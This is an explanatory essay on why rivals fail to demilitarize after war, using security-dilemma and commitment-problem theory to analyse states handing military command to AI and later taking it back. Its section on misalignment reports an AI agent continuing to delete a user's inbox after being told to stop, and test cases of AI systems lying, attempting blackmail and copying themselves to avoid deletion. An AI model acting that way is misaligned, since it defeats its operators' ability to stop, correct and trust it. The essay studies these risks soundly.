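# Continuing rivalry and the security dilemma as obstacles to demilitarizing after a war

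## What is undone after a war, and what handing command to AI means

When a war ends, governments usually demobilize, sending most of their soldiers home and closing the factories that supplied them. Demilitarizing is broader. It also means dismantling wartime ministries, intelligence services and emergency powers, and it is seldom complete. The United States cut its forces quickly after 1945 but made some of its wartime institutions permanent through the National Security Act of 1947.

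Continuing rivalry is one of the standard explanations for why states do not demilitarize after a war. A state that still faces a strong opponent may think it dangerous to give up what it built to fight, even when both sides would be safer if both did. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Rivals also face a commitment problem because they cannot make binding promises about what they will do once the balance of power has shifted.

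Military AI may give this difficulty a new form. During a war, a state might let an AI system direct its operations because its commanders could not keep up without one. After the war, the state would have to decide whether to take that authority back while its rival was still there and still running its own AI. This case is hypothetical. No government has publicly acknowledged giving an AI system command of major operations, and no public evidence shows that one has.

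### Forces, institutions and authority

What a war leaves behind falls under three heads: forces, institutions and delegated authority. They come apart at very different speeds.

Forces, meaning people and equipment, can shrink quickly. The British Army had about 3.8 million men at the armistice of November 1918 and fewer than 900,000 a year later. Soldiers wanted to go home and the Treasury wanted to stop paying them, so most of the pressure was to shrink the army.

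Institutions are the organizations that plan, coordinate, buy supplies and gather intelligence. In December 1916 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, set up a Cabinet secretariat to provide agendas and written minutes for the small group of ministers running the war. It survived the end of the war and a push to abolish it in 1922, and its descendant, the Cabinet Office, is still at the center of British government. Ministers found a record of their decisions useful even when they had no wish to fight another war.

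A single order can end delegated authority. An order of July 25, 1945, allowed American air commanders in the Pacific to drop further atomic bombs as each one became ready. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express approval.

Truman's order took effect at once because he and his advisers could make the decision themselves as soon as he wanted it back. Revocation, which means returning decisions from AI command to humans, would also take only an afternoon to order. But an army that had let an AI system direct its operations for several years might have disbanded planning staffs, trained fewer officers to do that work, and arranged its units and communications to suit the machine's pace. Training the officers and rebuilding the organizations needed to carry out the order could take years, so authority over operations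 may be the slowest of the three to return, though on paper it is the fastest.

### Decision support, command and the ground between them

AI decision support finds targets, ranks options or drafts plans for a human who decides. AI command means that an AI system has the authority to direct operations or order the use of force without a human deciding each major step. A general who reads an AI system's draft plan and rejects half of it is using decision support. If the general instead gives the system an objective and learns the next day which brigades it has moved, the general has handed over command.

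Public debate mostly concerns the narrower question of what part a human plays when a single weapon attacks a single target. The *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, sets out the categories that the US defense department uses for this. With a human "in the loop," a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop," the weapon picks targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop," the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human intervention.

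These categories do not determine who is in command. A drone that chooses its own target inside an area that a human commander has marked out for an hour is an autonomous weapon under human command. Conversely, an AI system could decide which airfields to strike, in what order and with which squadrons, while a human pilot releases every bomb. Each weapon would then have a human in the loop, but the AI system would be directing the campaign.

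A case is harder to classify as decision support or command when a human must approve a recommendation without the time or the independent information to judge it. An officer with twenty seconds per target cannot weigh each one. An officer with an hour is hardly better placed if every image, intercept and estimate he sees comes through the same system that made the recommendation. Both arrangements are formally decision support, but in practice the officer only signs off on what the system recommends.

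Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects armed forces to drift toward this middle case. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he argues that drone swarms will come too fast for human defenders, that the forces facing them will respond with more autonomy, and that once humans have handed over enough tasks, they will have to trust the system because they can no longer supervise it. His example is the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Humans were in the loop both times, but Scharre says automation contributed to their not understanding how the system worked. These accidents undercut the idea that a human approval step is a safeguard in itself, though two accidents with a much simpler machine cannot establish what will happen with modern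 AI.

After the second accident, the US military in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. This was something like a small revocation in the middle of a war, and it carried little risk because Iraq's air force did not fly against the invaders. The same decision would have been much riskier against an enemy with a working air force.

A better way to tell decision support from the middle case than counting rejected recommendations would be to insert deliberately wrong ones and see how many the officers catch. A low rejection rate proves little, since a very good system would also give officers few reasons to refuse. The distinction matters after a war as well as during one, because a state can slide into something close to AI command without anyone ordering it, and then it has no order to withdraw.

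### What "misaligned" means

A misaligned AI pursues aims its operators did not intend and would not accept. In a small civilian example that Scharre mentions, an AI agent, a program that takes actions on a user's behalf, began rapidly deleting the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta and continued after she told it to stop. The agent was working well mechanically, but it was doing something she did not want.

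This differs from sabotage, in which an enemy poisons the training data or plants a back door, and from ordinary error. The Patriot's operators and designers both wanted it to destroy enemy aircraft and missiles, but it misidentified two planes. Scharre also raises a worse possibility, that a highly capable system might secretly work against its own user. He notes that AI systems in tests have lied, tried to blackmail users and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. Nobody has publicly reported such conduct in a military operation. Still, a system that hides its aims would pass many of the checks that expose a faulty one.

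### Where armed forces stand in late 2026

Militaries already use AI decision support in war. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls its use for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran the most notable recent case. US Central Command, which ran that campaign, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. AI-assisted systems helped it reach that pace, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Planners usually choose many of the targets for an opening strike well in advance, so this average does not show that officers had only 86 seconds to approve each one. Still, at such a rate, officers may lack time to judge.

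It is also uncertain how closely people will watch these systems once they are in the field. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and that four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. By February, the office that teaches those tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

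There are also reports of weapons attacking with no human in the loop. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten drones had lost their communications link, found Russian soldiers with onboard AI and killed some of them. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian air defense commanders concluded that it had guided itself because they found a processor and cameras in it but apparently no antenna. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side and have not been independently confirmed. Even if they are accurate, they describe individual weapons launched by people, which is far from an AI system running an offensive.

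American policy pushes for faster adoption of AI while keeping responsibility with human commanders. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. In it he told the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed," and the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" through which authority passes. Read literally, the second definition leaves no place in the chain for a machine, but a definition in a policy memorandum is much weaker than a prohibition.

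The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. A dispute with the AI company Anthropic lay behind this requirement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided in January that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic when it refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The public text does not, however, require commanders to stay able to fight without such a system, as they would need to after revocation.

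Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text still seems to be in force. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses that this does not require a human in the loop, because a person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that plans a campaign and sends orders to human units would apparently fall outside it, so the best-known American rule on military autonomy barely covers AI command.

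On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Despite its name, a human four-star officer would lead it, and it would be a headquarters for drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo in which the project's leaders define the mission as building and sustaining affordable unmanned forces. They plan to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to begin operations by October 1. Vincent writes that the command needs authorization from Congress, but lawyers in The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* think the president could create it under existing law and might need legislation only for its special budget and purchasing powers. A Senate committee has drafted a similar command with its own budget line and dedicated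 career fields. Such arrangements give people a stake in keeping an institution, which is a large part of why institutions outlast the reasons for founding them.

Official evidence on China is thinner. Chinese military writers have for years discussed "intelligentization," the spread of AI through every part of warfare, and the government's 2019 defense white paper describes intelligent warfare as "on the horizon." The analyst Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) collects articles in which Chinese officers and strategists expected combat to become too fast for human minds, so that people would have to leave more decisions to machines. These articles are not doctrine and do not show what the Chinese army has fielded. In November 2024 Beijing publicly agreed with Washington that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and the two governments reached a further understanding in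 November 2026.

Rivalry is already part of the American argument for adopting military AI quickly. In his memorandum, Trump accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, but offers no evidence. Hegseth argued in January that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defense officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

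### Two rivals with AI in command

Suppose two rivals come out of a war undefeated. Each has let an AI system direct its operations and has reorganized its staffs and units around that system, and neither trusts the other. One government is considering revocation, but its generals believe, rightly or wrongly, that the rival would hold an advantage for as long as it alone kept AI command. Can the government safely take command back alone, or should it wait for a mutual rollback, in which rivals give up the same capability or authority together? Does the answer change if the AI system it depends on may be misaligned?

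## The security dilemma and how it differs from plain hostility

The security dilemma, an idea from the first years of the atomic age, could lead both governments to keep AI command even if neither wanted another war.

### Herz and Butterfield

John Herz, a German-born political scientist, named the security dilemma. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) starts from groups that live side by side with no authority above them. A group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. Herz regarded the standoff between the two atomic powers of his day as an extreme case of a dilemma as old as history. In his account, the dilemma can arise even if no group is ambitious, because it requires only that groups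 can hurt one another and that no authority prevents it.

Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, reached a similar idea at about the same time and set it out in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He put more weight on psychology, arguing that a government feels its own fear and knows it means no harm, but cannot feel the other side's fear and so takes its precautions as a sign of malice. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming this suspicion. If he was right, two rivals with AI command would be stuck whatever they tried. Later theorists were more hopeful because they thought the dilemma was severe in some conditions and mild in others.

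### Offense, defense and four worlds

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, worked out those conditions in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which compares states with householders. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but states seldom have such harmless precautions. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also blockade other countries, raid their coasts and cut off their colonies. Even if British ministers sincerely wished nobody ill, Germany would still have had reason to worry about the ships.

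Jervis argues that how much a precaution frightens others depends on two variables. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to defend one's own land. He splits this into a question about timing and a question about money, which is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough, a rival's extra $100 million calls for $50 million in reply, the reply to that is $25 million, and the arms race dies out. If it takes two dollars, each reply is larger than the last and the race has no natural end.

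When states would do better with their existing forces by striking first than by absorbing an attack, a crisis becomes dangerous even between governments that both want peace, because each knows the other may be tempted to strike first.

The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought this was hopeless, because the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at." Jervis concedes that many weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. But he thinks some cases are clear. A fort cannot occupy a neighbor's territory, and Russia's broad railway gauge hindered Russian armies advancing abroad as well as invaders. Where the difference is visible, peaceful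 states can recognize one another, and they get warning when a neighbor starts buying the means of attack.

Combining the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but both sides can often be safe at once |
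| **The postures look different** | No security dilemma, but attack may pay; aggressors give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left because its leaders believed they were there. Nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a defensive advantage, even though no state can defend its cities against them, because a state that can always retaliate has little to fear from a direct attack.

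### Where AI command falls

AI command belongs in the top row on the second variable, and this placement is fairly secure. A system that can move interceptors to meet a raid can also plan a raid, and an observer could not tell the two uses apart. The threat to a neighbor would depend largely on the forces the system controlled. A system in charge of minefields, coastal guns and short-range interceptors would pose very little threat. A government could also limit its AI system to air defense over its own territory, but a rival would have trouble confirming that limit, and the government could remove it with a short order.

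Its place on the left or the right of that row is much less certain. Speed seems to favor the attacker. Jervis counts strategies that depend on surprise as almost always offensive, and an AI system that could find and strike hundreds of targets in a day might cripple a slower opponent before its staff understood what was happening. Vulnerability could also favor the attacker. If each side's system ran in a few large data centers, each would have a reason to use its system before losing it, as with the unprotected bombers and missiles of the 1950s.

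AI could also help the defender. An attacker usually has to cross open ground or water, and AI that spots movement quickly makes the crossing more dangerous. Spreading copies of the system over many sites would remove much of the incentive to strike first. If two states both have secure nuclear forces, even a large advantage in conventional war might not threaten either homeland, unless AI also made it possible to find the other's missile submarines. But a state that has promised to protect a distant ally needs forces that can reach it, and those forces look threatening to its rival. The same two rivals could then be in the top right over their own territory and close to the top left over a disputed island or border.

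Nobody has fought a war under AI command, so there is no record to show whether it favors offense or defense, and even a war might not settle the question. Early analyses of the 1973 war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to the defense, but closer study left Jervis unable to reach any firm judgment. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, whether or not they are right. If an AI-directed offensive had won the decisive battle of the last war, both governments would probably expect the next war to go the same way, and their generals would be hard to persuade otherwise.

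### Spirals, failed deterrence and arms races

A rival that keeps its weapons may be frightened, or it may be waiting for a chance to attack, and the two cases call for nearly opposite policies. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, describes them as the spiral model and deterrence theory. In a spiral, each side arms out of fear without understanding how its behavior looks to others, and reassurance might have prevented the resulting war. Deterrence fails when a state that wants to change the status quo sees that nobody has the strength or will to stop it. Reassurance then makes things worse, because the aggressor takes restraint for weakness.

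The standard example of a spiral is 1914. Prussia's victories under Bismarck had persuaded European leaders that attackers won quickly and easily. Governments therefore secured allies in advance, raised military budgets whenever a neighbor did, and planned to move first, since each believed that an early attack could wreck the other's mobilization and knew that the other believed the same. At sea, submarines, mines and coastal guns plainly favored the defender, so the navies prepared to defend themselves and felt no pressure to strike first. On land, trenches and machine guns also gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but the generals did not realize it. Had the governments known, Jervis argues, each army would have rushed for its own trenches without alarming anyone.

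Jervis himself blames much of the hostility between Britain and Germany on poorly chosen German policy, and admits that his theory cannot easily explain why the same powers got through several earlier crises without war. He later called the history of 1914 ambiguous and noted that historians dispute it fiercely.

In the 1930s British leaders made the opposite mistake, treating Hitler as a man with limited grievances who would settle down once they were met. They had concluded that the First World War was an avoidable mistake, and they expected defense to dominate in any future war, so a relaxed policy seemed safe. Had Germany been content with the status quo, Jervis writes, both sides could easily have felt secure behind their fortifications. But Hitler wanted conquest, and his army looked for a way around the defenses. By January 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, doubted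 that Germany was arming only for defense. When Mussolini assured him that it was, Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any longer, and asked what the additional arms were for.

The British had learned a reasonable lesson from one war and applied it to a government it did not fit. Anyone who has just read about the security dilemma is liable to make the same mistake and see a predatory rival as a frightened one. Even specialists disagree about particular cases. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being surprised that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. Jervis used the term "deep security dilemma" for cases in which both sides would settle for security but no available arrangement could make both feel secure.

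In an arms race, two sides build up forces in response to each other. Unlike a security dilemma, it need not come from fear. Two governments bent on conquest can race, and so can two governments under pressure from their own arms manufacturers. A security dilemma can also exist without a race, because states also seek safety through alliances, buffer territory and railways. After a war, the dilemma could persist even if neither side built anything new and military budgets fell, because each government might keep AI command for fear of how the other would use it.

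One way to tell fear from ambition is that a frightened government would give up a military capability if it knew for certain that its rival would do the same.

### The choice as a game

The answer depends on how a government ranks four outcomes. Let R be the payoff to a state when both sides give up AI command, P when both keep it, T when the state alone keeps it, and S when the state alone gives it up. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gives it up. Each government chooses without knowing the other's choice.

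Giving up AI command brings *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average, and keeping it brings *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. If R is greater than T, giving it up is the better choice when

*p* > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

P − S is what a state loses by giving up its AI command while its rival keeps one. R − T is what it gains by giving up its command when its rival has done the same. The larger the possible loss is compared with the possible gain, the more confident the state has to be that its rival will give up its command too.

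Suppose each government gets 4 if both give up AI command (R), 3 if it alone keeps it (T), 2 if both keep it (P) and 0 if it alone gives it up (S). T is lower than R here because a state that alone kept AI command would have an edge but would also have to pay for it and live beside a frightened neighbor. By giving up AI command, a government gains 1 if its rival does the same and loses 2 if its rival doesn't, so it should do so only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A government that puts that chance at 60 percent should keep AI command, which brings it 2.6 on average against 2.4 for giving it up. If both governments make that estimate, both keep AI command and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 4 each. Each has then seen the other keep it, and its estimate will probably be lower next time.

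If T rises to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state whose rival gives up AI command gets 5 by keeping its own and 4 by giving it up. If the rival keeps AI command, the state gets 2 by keeping its own and 0 by giving it up. Keeping it is therefore better however likely the rival is to give it up, and complete trust in the rival would only make cheating safer.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what AI command is worth and governments do not decide from a table of payoffs. But the example shows that when both sides refuse to move, the cause and the remedy can differ even if the situations look identical from outside. With T = 3, the game is a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. With T = 5, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Better information about the rival can be enough to resolve a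 Stag Hunt, but a Prisoner's Dilemma needs a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect of playing again.

Jervis lists ways to make cooperation more likely, most of which correspond to a term in the formula. If cooperating alone did less harm to the state, so that S rose from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. Making deadlock more painful, so that P fell to 1 with S still at 0, would also lower it to one half. Inspection affects *p*, because a government that can see what its rival is doing does not have to guess. The numbers above are for an AI system that does what its operators want. A dangerous system would change several payoffs at once.

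Jervis also suggests dividing one large exchange into many small ones. If the two governments returned command to humans in ten equal steps, every payoff would shrink by a factor of ten and the threshold for each step would still be two thirds. But each side could watch the other before taking the next step, and a state that misjudged its rival would lose only a tenth as much. Repetition helps even when T = 5. Suppose the governments choose again every year, and after one betrayal both keep AI command for good. A government that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 every year, while one that goes on cooperating gets 4 every year. Cheating is the better choice only if a government values each year at less than a third of the one before. All of this assumes that a state can survive the first betrayal.

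Planners can also go wrong by leaving out one of the outcomes. A 1903 British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (R in the game). A general staff would make the same omission if the only alternative it considered to keeping AI command was giving it up alone.

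### Greedy states and signals of peace

Randall Schweller, an American political scientist, objected that the theory works only if no state is greedy. He reasoned that if every state wanted merely to keep what it had, there would be little to fear, and that if some state does want more, the others are right to fear it and face a threat rather than a dilemma. In the terms of the game, a greedy state is one for which T exceeds R. It will keep AI command whatever its rival does, and a peaceful neighbor that gives up its own repeats the mistake peaceful states made in the 1930s.

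But governments do not know which kind of rival they face. Two peaceful states have a security dilemma if they cannot rule out greed in each other. Real greed does not remove the problem either. Jervis notes that even a highly aggressive state can end up in a war it did not want, because each side fears a surprise attack. Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, adds in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that a state may be both greedy and insecure, so a firm policy and a reassuring one may each be only partly right. He also concedes to Schweller that a peaceful state facing a greedy rival may come to want expansion for its own safety, which turns its Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

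John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argues that states can never be sure that others lack offensive intentions, and that this gives them a lasting reason to gather as much power as they can. This view is known as offensive realism. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi contrasts it with the defensive realists' reply that most states are fairly secure most of the time and that expansion is often futile or self-defeating.

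Suppose, in the game, that a peaceful rival would certainly give up AI command and a greedy one certainly would not. With the first set of numbers, a government then needs to be more than two thirds sure that its rival is peaceful before giving it up too, which is a demanding standard but well short of certainty. If being the only one to give it up would be ruinous, say S = −20, the threshold rises to about 96 percent, and Mearsheimer's advice begins to look prudent. The disagreement is therefore partly about how badly a state would be hurt by wrongly trusting its rival. Glaser objects to assuming the worst in every case, because that leads to policies more provocative than the evidence warrants.

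He and Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who uses game theory, also argue that a government can learn about its rival's motives from what the rival does. Kydd showed that even fully rational states can fall into a spiral. Suppose one government arms out of fear, but its rival thinks it may already know that it is safe. The arming then looks like evidence of greed. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, reasoned this way before the Senate in 1949, when he assumed Moscow knew that NATO was defensive. He said that any nation that claimed the new treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them.

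The same logic works in reverse if a state does something that a greedy state would be unlikely to do. Speeches about peace are not evidence of peaceful aims, because a greedy state can make them just as easily. But a government that scraps forces it would need for conquest, or builds fixed defenses when it could afford an invasion fleet, gives up something that a greedy government would badly want to keep. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is peaceful. If every peaceful state would make a certain concession and only one greedy state in five would, seeing the concession should raise the estimated chance that the rival is peaceful to five in six, above the two-thirds threshold. If greedy states would make the concession just as readily, the estimate should stay at one half.

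The signal has to hurt a greedy state's plans but be bearable for a peaceful state, and there may be few such signals. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, finds that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense look different and neither has the advantage. Where defense has the advantage, every state builds defenses, so building them reveals little, and a state has to make large concessions to prove its good will. If AI command does belong in the top row of the table, it fails the first condition. A partial step might work better, such as returning long-range strikes to human command while leaving air defense to the AI system, because an aggressor would be most reluctant to give up AI command of long-range strikes.

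The rival would still have to notice the step and interpret it as intended. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler stress in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022) that the recipient of a signal ultimately decides what it means. Even a correctly read signal is evidence only about the present government. Its successor may want something different, which is the root of the commitment problem.

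## Why rivals cannot bind themselves to disarm

A promise to disarm can fail because a new government breaks it, but it can also fail when the government and its aims stay the same. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) explains this second kind of failure as a commitment problem. Two states may know of a deal that both prefer to fighting and still be unable to make it, because one of them would later have a reason to break the deal and nobody could stop it from doing so.

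Fearon, an American political scientist, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without an effective sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again does not help, because a man who has been shot dead cannot retaliate.

### Why knowing the rival's motives is not enough

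In the security dilemma, states distrust each other because they cannot see each other's motives or because those motives may change. In Fearon's argument, states understand each other perfectly and their motives never change, but distrust arises because the situation gives one side a reason to break its word. Fearon thinks two governments in a pure Stag Hunt could resolve their distrust by talking, but talking would not remove one side's reason to cheat.

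One of Fearon's main cases is a state whose rival is growing stronger. Even if it expects no attack, the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival can win a war. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid being attacked first. But a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a bolder policy, which Austria would have had to accept. Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, though he does not claim that fear of Russia's growing strength caused the war by itself.

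Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a coming shift in strength must be to give a state reason to fight now. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something both want, and a war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 percent, so fighting now is worth 40 percent to each. Both would prefer a permanent equal split, which gives each 50 percent. Now suppose both know that the rival's chance of winning will soon rise from 50 percent to 80. The rival could then expect 64 percent from a war and would settle for no less, leaving the other state 36 percent, which is less than the 40 it can expect from fighting now. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 60 percent, the other state could keep 52 percent and would have no reason to fight.

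For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, fighting becomes the better choice when

D(1 − d) > d

where D is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. With d at one fifth, the danger begins when D passes 25 percentage points. Neither state in this example is mistaken about anything. Powell adds that learning more about a rival can even bring war closer. Britain went to war in 1939 after its leaders had become more certain that they could not accept what it would take to satisfy Hitler.

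A state that disarms on its own is deliberately creating a shift of this kind. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory, because a state that gives some up will find the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, largely because it could not trust him not to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked. A state deciding whether to give up AI command is in a similar position if that command is what keeps its rival's demands modest. But it can simply refuse to disarm, which is more likely than starting a war to avoid being weakened.

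Most rivals are at peace most of the time even though no authority enforces their promises, so the lack of enforcement cannot explain why one deal fails and another holds. *War Is in the Error Term* makes this objection, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Fearon accepts that something more has to explain the difference. Powell's formula provides part of the explanation by identifying the cases in which strength shifts far and quickly relative to the cost of fighting.

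### Disarming beside an enemy

Civil wars provide the clearest evidence, because a settlement usually requires former enemies to disarm while living in the same country. Barry Posen (1993), a political scientist at MIT, extended the security dilemma to such enemies. When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, ethnic, religious and cultural groups no longer had a sovereign above them and had to look after their own safety, as states do. Posen called this "emerging anarchy" and applied the idea to the break-up of Yugoslavia and to relations between Russia and Ukraine. It fits Somalia less well, because Siad Barre's own regime did much to destroy the state there.

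Posen's account helps explain why such groups arm, and Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) explains why they find it so hard to stop. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars Walter studied, and in 16 of those they drafted at least a cease-fire, which counts against the common explanation that ethnic hatred or indivisible stakes ruled out compromise. In seven countries they signed peace treaties that broke down within a year.

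She argues that when two states stop fighting, they can keep their armies behind their own borders. If one of them cheats, the other is about as strong as it was before the treaty, and perhaps stronger because it has had time to rest and resupply. Two factions in one country, however, have to merge into a single state with a single army. Each must disband the forces that protect it before there is a government or police force it can trust, and for a while it can neither punish a violation nor survive an attack. Both sides know this, so neither can rely on the other's promise, even a sincere one. Many refuse to sign, and those that do are so nervous that a minor violation can make the agreement collapse.

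Walter concludes that the factions could not design a safer path by themselves. Disarming in small reciprocal steps only postpones the moment when a faction can no longer defend itself, and its enemy can wait for that moment. People may reject a plan that is 95 percent safe if they think the other 5 percent means annihilation. Joint councils and new courts offer little reassurance while former partisans staff them. Robert Mugabe led rebels against white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In 1977 he said he would rather control the army and leave every seat in parliament to Ian Smith, the white prime minister, than have a majority in parliament while Smith controlled the army.

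An outside power can help by promising to protect both sides until a new government and army exist. According to Walter, this guarantor needs a stake in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and some way to show that it will keep its promise, such as soldiers already on the ground. In Rhodesia in 1979, Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some to the camps where the rebels assembled. Many of the camps were near the border so that the rebels could escape if attacked. White Rhodesians kept control of the air force and the right to British citizenship, which gave them a way out too.

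In all six wars where an outside power gave a guarantee, the parties reached a settlement that lasted at least five years. In the 35 wars without one, only two did, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Armed peasants or tribes whose loyalty could be bought had done most of the fighting in both wars, so the leaders had no partisan armies to disband. Neither ethnic division nor the presence of a mediator reliably predicted the outcome. Once talks had begun, the only other condition that clearly improved the odds was a military stalemate, which Walter thinks reassured both sides that neither could easily overrun the other.

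### Whether guarantors chose the easy cases

Outside powers may offer guarantees only where a settlement would have held anyway. Walter therefore looked separately at the 17 wars with talks, a fairer comparison than all 41. All six wars with guarantees ended in lasting settlements, compared with two of the other eleven. If the guarantees had been spread at random among the 17 wars, the chance that all six would go to the eight wars with lasting settlements would have been about one in 440. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but outside powers could still have picked the most promising of the 17.

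The histories of individual negotiations are more persuasive evidence that guarantees matter, because some parties settled their quarrel but, without guarantees, did not fully carry out their agreements. In Uganda in 1985 the two sides agreed on a new national army and shared leadership of its military council, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and the parties never implemented the terms. In Chad in 1979 the factions formed a joint government, but the African force meant to protect the deal did not arrive on time, and by the following March the government had collapsed.

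Walter's classification is open to criticism because she counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, which partly builds success into the definition. Only two cases had guarantees of this size, both in Lebanon. One is the 1976 agreement, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Without that agreement, guarantees succeeded in five cases out of five, or five out of six if Chad is counted as a failed guarantee. The pattern survives these changes, but it rests on a handful of wars.

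Later studies have mostly supported the idea that outsiders help, though many measure the presence of peacekeepers, which is broader than a promise to fight. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review that Walter co-wrote, finds a strong link between peacekeepers and reduced violence across numerous statistical studies, despite well-known problems with peacekeeping. Roland Paris (2014) concludes that UN peacekeeping works on average but not every time, and that better financed and better armed forces do better. This agrees with Walter's view that unarmed observers with no military backing do little good. *Peacekeeping* is more skeptical and says it is mostly wishful thinking to hope that peacekeepers also make a political settlement easier to reach. This does not contradict the evidence that peacekeepers reduce violence, since they could stop the fighting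 without resolving the dispute.

### Two great powers without a guarantor

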